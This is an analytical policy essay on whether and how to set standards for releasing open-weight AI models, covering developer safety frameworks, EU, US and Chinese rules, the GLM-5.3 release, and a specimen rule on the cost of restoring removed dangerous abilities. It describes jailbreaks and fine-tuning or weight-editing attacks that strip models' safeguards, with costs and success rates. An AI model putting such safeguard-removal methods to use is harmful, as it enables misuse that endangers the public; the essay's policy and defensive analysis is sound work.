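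The lag was observed while several capable developers were willing to publish their models, and it could change. If all of them withheld their models, the delay would last until one of them published. It would be hard to get them all to do this. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that in August, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. The computer scientist Ion Stoica told Hall that he doubted restrictions on American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere.

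### Rare attacks and missing records

A record without disasters is weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. If open release raised the yearly chance of a major pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, a little less than Greenblatt's estimate, the chance of seeing no extra pandemic in ten years would still be 99 percent, compared with 100 percent if open release added no risk.

The models that matter most are also very new. In the American terrorism cases that Zhang used for his scheme, a quarter of the plots took at least 286 days to plan. By early December 2026, GLM-5.2 had been public for 172 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro for a month. An attacker who began planning the day either model was released might not have acted yet.

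In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) work around the missing data by asking how such an attack might happen and which decisions by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to it. They end with nine falsifiable predictions. Recording predictions in advance makes an attack harder to explain away, but these can be tested only once an attack occurs.

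## Release standards written by developers

Developers have to decide how hard dangerous knowledge should be to access before each release, rather than after an attack, and they mostly follow rules they wrote themselves. Zhang describes these safety policies as sets of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has passed a certain level of dangerous ability, the developer must add a certain safeguard. This might mean limiting the model to verified users at a lower level, or not releasing it publicly at a higher one.

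Nobody can limit downloaded weights to verified users, so the level at which a developer refuses to release a model matters much more for open models than for closed ones.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a set of rules for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues adapted the rules from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. That framework often assumes that the developer can check who its users are and filter the model's outputs. The new rules apply only to models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models available.

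Tse and colleagues keep the earlier framework's "red lines", which are outcomes nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model needs stronger safeguards. To judge how much margin an open-weight model needs, a developer considers four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model, and who will oversee them.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, honest mistakes and faults in the model itself.
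- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do once a well-resourced attacker has retrained it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society could withstand the harm and recover from it, for example because its computer systems are secure.

The risk a release creates depends on environment, threat source and capability, while resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release would create more risk than that. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable in three years if defences improve.

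Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of all four dimensions but do not say how to score or weigh them. Two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same facts, and nobody could show that either had broken the rules. Resilience is particularly hard to apply. The framework refers to "the resilience of the receiving society", but published model weights become available in every country at once, including those with the weakest defences.

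For the threat source, the framework describes four kinds of actor:

| Actor | Resources |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools; they don't change the weights |
| Skilled developers | One server and public tools for fine-tuning or editing a model |
| Professional teams | Enough engineering skill to retrain the whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's own |

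This is an attacker-budget rule that sets no limits on money or time. A skilled developer with the right training text could carry out the attack that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. OpenAI's simulated attacker was closer to a well-resourced actor. Tse and colleagues warn against looking at any group in isolation, because one group can pass an altered model on to another.

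### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. A closed model's filters and account checks remove some of the risk, and an open-weight model reaches more people who might alter it.

The difference could be large. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a closed model, its safeguards stop 90 percent of them, and one in ten of the rest carries out an attack. That makes 10 attacks. If the developer published the weights and all 1,000 people got past the safeguards, there would be 100. To keep the number at 10, the open-weight model would have to be so much less useful that only 1 percent succeeded. If the closed model's safeguards stopped only half of the people, the success rate with the open-weight model would have to fall from 10 to 5 percent to match it.

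Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be, which depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. They accept that these safeguards sometimes fail too. They suggest that developers might be able to raise the threshold over time if outside researchers find and report threats.

### Three zones and no recovery cost

After the analysis, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

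| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even from copies that somebody has uncensored or retrained for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or offer the model as a service while evaluating the weights |
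| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release |

None of the zones sets a minimum for the effort or money needed to recover dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues say that the remaining risk depends largely on whether safety training survives further training, but they don't specify how many training steps or how much spending it must survive. While safeguards are so easy to remove, a demanding minimum would block the release of nearly every capable model, and an easy one would achieve little. But without a minimum, a developer can call its safeguards durable without passing any particular test.

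The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level needs standard tests, and one well below that level needs only simplified tests and self-governance.

This is a questionable yardstick because attackers may not be able to use what closed models can do. It also shifts as closed models improve, so a model that would need standard tests today could qualify for simplified ones in six months, even if society's defences hadn't improved. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities should change the threshold, but they set no schedule for the review.

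### The release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.ai made the model and helped write the framework, so the example isn't independent.

The order of events matches their description. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. A small group of partners got access first. Z.ai published the weights on August 28, after what its executive Li Zixuan called two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report.

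*GLM-5.3*, the model card Z.ai posted on Hugging Face, gives many benchmark scores but no results from those two weeks of evaluation. Outsiders can't tell what the partners found or what result would have stopped the release. Z.ai announced the timetable before the work was finished, which suggests it expected to release the model whatever the partners found, or at least didn't expect them to find anything serious.

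During the delay, Z.ai handled the model as the framework recommends for the yellow zone. Unrestricted publication is only for models in the green zone, where the risk must be acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards. Tse and colleagues don't say which zone GLM-5.3 was in or what moved it from yellow to green.

The safeguards can't have made much difference after release. Z.ai told Reuters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against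 Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have an interest in the comparison. Still, the result is what one would expect from the earlier experiments on refusal training.

The licence also adds little protection. It requires a security review only if an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion, such as a large cloud company, wants to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, so the requirement wouldn't cover a criminal. Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

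Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. A two-week delay is long enough to fix some flaws, but defenders already had a longer head start because Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations in April. Fasano and colleagues say that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

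GLM-5.3 also shows how hard it is to do a worst-case test well. Given six hours for each of 869 tasks that involved developing attacks, it completed 130, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 70 for Kimi K3. According to the model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from later training. Under the framework, developers should assess what a well-resourced actor could get out of a model. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and such an actor could apparently have trained them into something close to GLM-5.3. A tester of GLM-5.2 would have had to foresee that further training could more than triple the number of completed tasks.

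Z.ai wrote in the model card that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", although Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. Both accounts can be true, but a company that is trying to improve a dangerous ability has good reason to plan the safety evaluation before starting that work.

### Meta's thresholds

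Meta updated its safety policy in April 2026 and described the changes in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* relies mainly on uplift. Meta asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, such as a chemical or biological attack. That wording leaves Meta to judge how large a contribution is acceptable.

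Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model a risk level, usually after tests on a version without safety measures. Later, one of them can approve release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The company's board oversees compliance.

Meta says it tests for the upper limit of a model's ability, using the tools and supporting software available in the proposed deployment. This works well for a closed service, because Meta decides which tools the model gets. After an open release, users can run the model on any computer, give it any tools and train it further. A test of the upper limit would therefore have to include hostile fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.

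Meta also compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', to anticipate risks and put its results in context. This is a more modest use of the comparison than approving a model's release because a rival has already released something similar.

If Meta opens a model it previously kept closed, the framework calls for a prompt update to the model's published risk report. This rule became relevant in August, when Meta, according to Fortune (2026), said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. In October Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta hasn't promised to open the weights of every model. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it wouldn't say whether it would release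 the weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### OpenAI's fixed levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which applied to gpt-oss, sets fixed levels of dangerous capability. Tampering matters under the framework if it could raise a model to the High level. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss combined such a limit with an attacker budget and a comparison with other models. An internal safety group advises on release decisions, and the company's leadership makes them.

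Under the same version, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High ability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The last condition would be hard to meet with open weights. If the rival is a closed model with even modest filters, an open-weight model with the same ability would almost certainly have weaker protection. OpenAI could use the clause more easily if the rival model's weights were also public.

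### Amazon, Nvidia, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Amazon comes closest to setting a numerical limit on uplift. It counts uplift as material only if attack plans improve by at least a tenth of the grading scale. But Amazon applied this limit to a model it could still retrain and filter, so the limit doesn't show what the company would accept in a model with published weights.

In Zhang's survey, Nvidia's safety policy did not describe an attacker and DeepSeek had published little or no description of one, so outsiders can't tell how strong an attack either company's models must withstand.

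Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced its new Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not set a release standard. To do that, Moonshot would have to say how much of this ability would have been too much to publish, and how it tested whether users could train the ability back in.

### A slightly better model that is cheap to alter

A hypothetical developer wants to publish a model slightly better than existing open-weight models. In a trial, novices write plans for a dangerous task, and experts grade the plans on a ten-point scale. Novices average 3.0 points with the internet alone, 4.2 with the best existing open-weight model and 4.4 with the new one. Both models have had their refusals removed and received extra training from a skilled team. Undoing the new model's safeguards costs $200. All the differences in scores are statistically significant.

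| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum recovery cost of $10,000 | Fail | The attack costs $200 |
| At most 1 point of uplift over the internet | Fail | The model adds 1.4 points |
| At most 1 point of uplift over existing open-weight models | Pass | The model adds 0.2 points |
| Fixed ceiling of 5 points | Pass | The model reaches 4.4 |
| Fixed ceiling of 4 points | Fail | The model reaches 4.4 |

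Amazon's limit would block the release of this model under the internet-only comparison from its trial. Meta's decision would depend on which baseline its executives used to judge whether the model contributed substantially. OpenAI's High level and the red lines that Tse and colleagues adopt both work like fixed ceilings, so whether they would block the release depends on where they are set. With a ceiling of 4 points, the developer would have to withhold the model even though anyone could download one nearly as dangerous. OpenAI's clause about rivals covers this kind of case.

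The attack's $200 cost affects only the first verdict. The other rules apply to a model whose safeguards an attacker has already defeated, so their verdicts would be the same if the attack had cost $200,000, which OpenAI's simulated attacker could also afford. Tse and colleagues would presumably count the higher cost in the developer's favour, since they care how durable safeguards are, but they don't say by how much. Under rules like these, a developer gains little by making its safeguards a thousand times more expensive to undo, unless the cost exceeds the budget of the strongest attacker in the test.

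### Pointing to rivals

One objection to letting developers justify a release by comparing their model with everyone else's is that each can name another company as its reason to publish, so no one is responsible for the overall level of risk. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models. A year later, Fortune reported that Mark Zuckerberg had presented Meta's open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to Anthropic's restricted Mythos.

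A defender of comparing new models with existing open-weight models can answer that the comparison only excuses developers who are behind. Whoever has the most capable open-weight model has to justify its release in some other way. GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, well ahead of Kimi K3, so the comparison counted against releasing it.

A developer with the strongest open model can still cite a stronger closed model, which for Z.ai was Mythos 5. But Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, so its existence doesn't show that criminals could already do what GLM-5.3 would let them do.

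Zuckerberg's argument about competition is hard to reconcile with a claim that the release adds no risk. Meta needs a better model than DeepSeek's and Moonshot's to win their users, but that model adds no risk only if it is no better than theirs at dangerous tasks. A developer could meet both conditions by improving its model only at harmless work, though it would have to show this with tests. GLM-5.3's ability to attack software improved along with its coding.

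Even a comparison that counts only what attackers can actually get doesn't limit the total risk. To limit it, a developer needs a ceiling that doesn't rise when rivals publish. The red lines in the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework could serve this purpose if developers stated them precisely enough to test and didn't relax them when a competitor crossed one. But a company has little reason to adopt a ceiling before others do, because it may lose users to a rival whose model is just as dangerous as the one it withheld, without making an attack much less likely.

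## Government rules and proposals for a difficulty standard

A government can set one standard for every company it has power over, so no company loses users by being the first to adopt it. But the main laws and official guidelines in force in December 2026 don't set a minimum for how hard dangerous knowledge must be to recover from a published model. The European Union's code of practice comes closest. Developers who follow it need safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, but the code doesn't specify how strong an attack they must withstand.

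### The European Union's open-ended standard

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the exemption ends if a model has "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also apply the label to models below that threshold. The larger gpt-oss model is probably below the threshold, because its 2.1 million chip-hours of training would come to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations even if every chip ran at its full rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second.

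The rules also apply to foreign companies, and offering a download counts as putting a model on the market. A Chinese developer that publishes weights for Europeans to download therefore has the same duties as a French one.

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they have done so by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). It contains a version of each of the three standards, but no numbers:

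- **Recovery cost:** safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer plans to release the model.
- **Attacker budget:** evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.
- **Marginal uplift:** a model has lighter duties if it scores no higher than an earlier model that counts as safe and has no other feature that would add materially to the risk.

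Developers must also add a safety margin in case someone gets around the safeguards, and consider whether the safeguards will weaken over time. Developers choose the numbers themselves and justify them to the EU's AI Office, so one company could plan for a hobbyist with $1,000 and another for a criminal group with $1 million.

Under the Act, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.2 percent as many chip-hours as training did. So in practice, only the original developer has a duty to anticipate such an attack.

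The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

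*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. For an open-weight model, a recall could remove the official download and stop European companies from offering the model. It couldn't remove copies already downloaded to private machines, so the Commission's strongest power is much weaker after release than before it.

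### American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law covers open-weight models but lets each developer set its own thresholds.

Under SB 53, a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't use this clause to excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's open-weight model gives the same one. This keeps the baseline from rising with each release, but the clause covers only information, not what a model can do as an agent.

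President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary review. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director bases this decision on a classified test of cyber ability. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars reading the order as creating a mandatory licence.

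In practice, the government has put considerable pressure on developers. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, states a common criticism in its title.

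Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models. The government therefore reviews only models that a company could still withdraw. Its secret threshold also concerns how well a model can hack, and wouldn't measure how hard that ability is to restore once a developer has removed it.

Members of Congress have proposed several laws on frontier AI but passed none. One draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, takes the general approach of reviewing models before release for risks in cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*. The article proposes that a neutral technical body set the standards and that authorised auditors test models against them. The technical body would have to decide how strong an attack a published model must withstand.

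### Chinese guidance

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. According to *Beyond the Binary*, they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. In 2024, a national standards committee issued voluntary guidance advising developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. The guidance doesn't specify how well this filtering must hold up against someone who trains the knowledge back in.

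### Two earlier American approaches

California came closer to a difficulty standard in 2024 with SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified copies of it would cause mass casualties or comparable harm. If someone spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model and used enough computing power, the result would have counted as a new model and become that person's responsibility.

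In effect, SB 1047 made developers responsible for guarding against attackers with up to $10 million to spend. That is more than OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, and 50,000 times the estimated $200 cost of the full attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. But the bill didn't require a model to withstand every attack below $10 million, because a developer could comply by taking reasonable care. The $10 million also covered only computing, although data and skill may be the larger obstacles. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

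In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of its report, sets out arguments for and against restrictions. Restrictions might make biological weapons harder to develop, but they could also slow safety research, drive investment abroad and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech.

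Monitoring would give the government time to build expertise and then act against specific dangers. But evidence gathered after a release can only affect decisions about later models. For monitoring to prevent harm, the government would have to test models before release or learn enough from closed models to anticipate what open ones will soon be able to do.

### The House report and export controls

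In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees estimate that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model for "a few thousand dollars in compute". They also describe a possible case of serious misuse in late September and early October, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also offers its models as a service, so the attacker may not have used downloaded weights.

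Much of the report concerns American companies' dependence on Chinese technology. Its recommendations include building American alternatives, finding out which Chinese models companies run, and sharing information about threats. These steps could help defenders but wouldn't make any model harder to misuse.

The committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such restrictions might make attackers wait longer for the next capable open-weight model, whatever the United States decides.

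Export controls are the American government's main tool against foreign developers, but they don't suit published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a rule issued in January 2025 controlled the export of some closed weights but excluded published ones. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

Computing is one such chokepoint. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) calls for direct action against Chinese developers, alleging that they smuggle chips, use data centres abroad to get around controls and copy American models. By contrast, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue on the legal site Lawfare that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States would do better to regulate AI at home.

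Limits on chips could delay dangerous models, but they also delay harmless ones. A Chinese developer that filtered out dangerous knowledge would face the same limits as one that didn't, so the limits give Chinese developers no reason to filter.

### Proposals for deciding what to publish

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness. Most models would remain freely available. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, after applying much as they now do for access to medical records in the UK Biobank. Other researchers could use it in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. The proposal leaves government safety institutes and outside experts to define the thresholds.

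Staged access would make these restrictions temporary. A developer would release the model to a small group, look for problems and publish the weights only if none emerged. The EU code lists this as a possible safeguard. Staged access gives outsiders time to attack the model while the developer can still cancel the wider release, but each additional tester could leak the weights.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a mandatory review of open and closed models and a ban on those that fail. MacCarthy argues that testing open models is worthwhile even though people can remove their safeguards, because people can also fine-tune closed models. That argument is incomplete, since a company can screen fine-tuning on its own service. A better argument is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them,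 as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

MacCarthy also argues that a ban could work through hosting sites and cloud companies, but this depends on the model's size. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip, which an attacker could own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1,400 gigabytes and need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent those chips, and a cloud company could refuse to run a banned model if the company could recognise it.

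The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) offers four classes of US intervention against biological risks from open-weight models. Most would apply only if the government concluded, for example from standard tests, that the risk was unacceptable. Waiting for that conclusion avoids restricting models too early, but to act quickly the government would have to agree on the test and the limit beforehand.

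Governments could also restrict access to hazardous biological data. Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest that this would work best for new data on the most dangerous viruses, if the restrictions were in place before anyone published it. Vetted scientists could still apply to use the data. Restricting it would also affect foreign developers who ignore American or European rules on models, provided the data never leaked. It would do little about knowledge already in textbooks and journals.

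### A specimen rule

A difficulty standard needs an attacker, a task and a period of time. The following rule is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it:

> A developer may publish a model's weights only if no actor with $50,000 and one month could restore the dangerous ability at any time in the two years after release.

The budget would cover nearly all the European terrorist plots that Zhang used for his scheme. It falls between RAND's second and third tiers, so the rule would not protect against major criminal groups or states.

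Because attacks get cheaper, the model must withstand more than $50,000 worth of attack on the day of release. At the hardware-only rate of 1.4 times a year, an attack must cost $50,000 × 1.4², or $98,000, on that day. At the combined rate of 4.2, the figure is $50,000 × 4.2², or $882,000. The $200 attack on the filtered models would have to become 490 times as expensive to reach the lower figure and 4,410 times as expensive to reach the higher one.

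Some small models could never pass, because an attacker could train a replacement for less than $98,000. Training one of the models in *Deep Ignorance* from scratch, for example, would cost $42,000 to $54,000. The regulator would need to exempt models that aren't dangerous even after a successful attack, or the rule would ban them just because they are cheap to train.

### Which attacks and costs to count

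The regulator would first have to list the attacks a model must withstand. Testers should fine-tune the model on dangerous text and also on harmless text, which is enough to undo some unlearning. They should also rewrite the weights to make the model learn faster, and give it a search tool that can supply missing documents.

The rule must also define when an ability counts as restored. Testers could compare the altered model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data, but few developers would pay to train a large model twice. A fixed test score would be cheaper and would hold different companies' models to the same limit. The test should use tasks that resemble the dangerous work, rather than measure how well the model predicts scientific papers.

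A model could pass or fail depending on whether the standard counts the cost of data. Suppose an attacker needs $200 of computing and a collection of documents that costs $60,000 to assemble. If data costs count, the model passes for the full two years as long as the price of the documents doesn't fall. But somebody could post the collection online a week after release, and the next attacker would then need only $200. A cautious regulator would count data costs only for material that is unlikely to leak.

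The time limit also affects data and skill more than computing. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, $50,000 pays for 25 chips running all month. An attacker could rent 250 and finish in three days, but renting more chips wouldn't let them find and check documents ten times as fast.

Sharing creates a loophole in the wording. If someone with $1 million restored the ability and published the result, the developer wouldn't have broken the rule. To close it, the regulator would have to base the budget on the richest group likely to share a restored model, which might be a well-meaning company like the start-up in METR's example.

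### Who tests, and at what cost

Developers know their models best but have the most to gain if the models pass. The EU code generally requires independent evaluators as well, unless the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. The code suggests that 20 business days, about four weeks, is enough for most evaluations. Giving a simulated attacker the specimen rule's full month would therefore leave no time to prepare the test or analyse the results.

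A government could do the tests itself if it had enough specialists. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. They might be able to check developers' evidence and test a few important models by attacking them, but they probably couldn't do this for every new release.

The tests would also be expensive. To show that a $98,000 attack fails, someone has to spend about that much trying it. Testing nine kinds of attack, the number in *TamperBench*, would cost $882,000 at the lower requirement and $7.9 million at the higher one. The higher total is more than the cost of training the larger gpt-oss model at October prices. Testers could save money by running shorter attacks and extrapolating, but the result would be less reliable. They could also stop as soon as one attack succeeded,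 so rejecting a weak safeguard would cost much less than approving a strong one.

### What margin to add, and when approval expires

Even an expensive test can miss the best attack. Rosati and colleagues made one small model recover about 11 times as fast just by rewriting its weights. A regulator could require enough margin that a model would still meet the standard after one such discovery.

| Requirement | Costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year | Costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year |
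|---|---|---|
| Two years, no margin | $98,000 | $882,000 |
| Two years, with an 11-fold margin | $1.1 million | $9.7 million |
| Five years, no margin | $269,000 | $65 million |

With the margin and the faster rate, the required cost exceeds the $5.8 million to $7.4 million needed to train the larger gpt-oss model from scratch, so no safeguard on that model could meet the requirement. The regulator would then have to accept a smaller margin or a shorter period, or ban the publication of such models when their dangerous ability is merely hidden.

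The regulator could instead calculate an expiry date from the measured cost. If recovery costs $300,000 today, the cost will fall to $50,000 in 5.3 years at the slower rate and in 1.2 years at the faster one. Regular retests would reduce this uncertainty by replacing forecasts with measurements based on current prices and attacks. The EU code already asks developers to update their reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

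Expiry has less effect on an open-weight model than on a medicine or an aircraft, because people can keep using the copies they have. A regulator could still order hosting sites to stop offering the model and warn those who defend against the attacks it makes possible. The period should therefore depend on how long other protections will take to put in place. Transformer suggests stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example. If that would take five years, a safeguard that lasts two would leave three years without either protection.

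### Objections to a difficulty standard

A developer might design safeguards that pass the official test without making the model much harder to misuse. This could happen even if the developer acted in good faith, since other researchers got past TAR after its designers had tested it extensively.

The usual remedy is to keep part of the test secret. The American framework does this, but Granados Hernández, in *AI Confusion*, objects that allies can't see the criteria or be sure the administration won't change them at its discretion. A regulator could publish the attacker's budget, the pass mark and the general kinds of attack, and keep the exact questions and methods secret until the test is over. It could also pay outsiders who break an approved safeguard within the budget, to give skilled attackers a reason to report weaknesses.

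Foreign developers might also ignore the rule. If one of them publishes an equally capable model without safeguards six months later, a two-year barrier on a domestic model delays attackers by six months at most. Just Security proposes requiring both Chinese and American models to pass safety tests before they can enter the American market. That would give companies that want American customers a reason to comply, but attackers could still download models that are barred from sale in the United States.

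A national rule would work best while the country's own developers had the most dangerous open-weight models, or if other governments adopted a similar one. MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could cooperate on narrow, technical risks, as they already do against online scam centres. Until they cooperated, a regulator could suspend the requirement for abilities that anyone can already get from a comparable foreign model. This would spare domestic developers a pointless burden, but it would also let the least careful foreign company determine which abilities domestic developers could release.

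The objection that identifies the clearest immediate harm is that barriers also stop honest researchers. A vaccine scientist would face the same $98,000 barrier as an attacker, and some safeguards, such as SpecDef, block all fine-tuning, even for harmless purposes. Vetted access to the complete model would help scientists at established institutions, but it would do less for independent researchers and small laboratories in poorer countries, who may lack the credentials or the time to apply.

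A regulator could limit this burden by also setting a maximum for how much a safeguard may reduce a model's useful abilities, as Proud and Fram's first condition does. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would probably pass, but TAR, which cut one model's general score by more than half, should fail no matter how well it resisted attack. A model can lose much of its ability in one field with little change in its general score, so the regulator would also need to ask vaccine researchers what the filtered model can no longer do for them.
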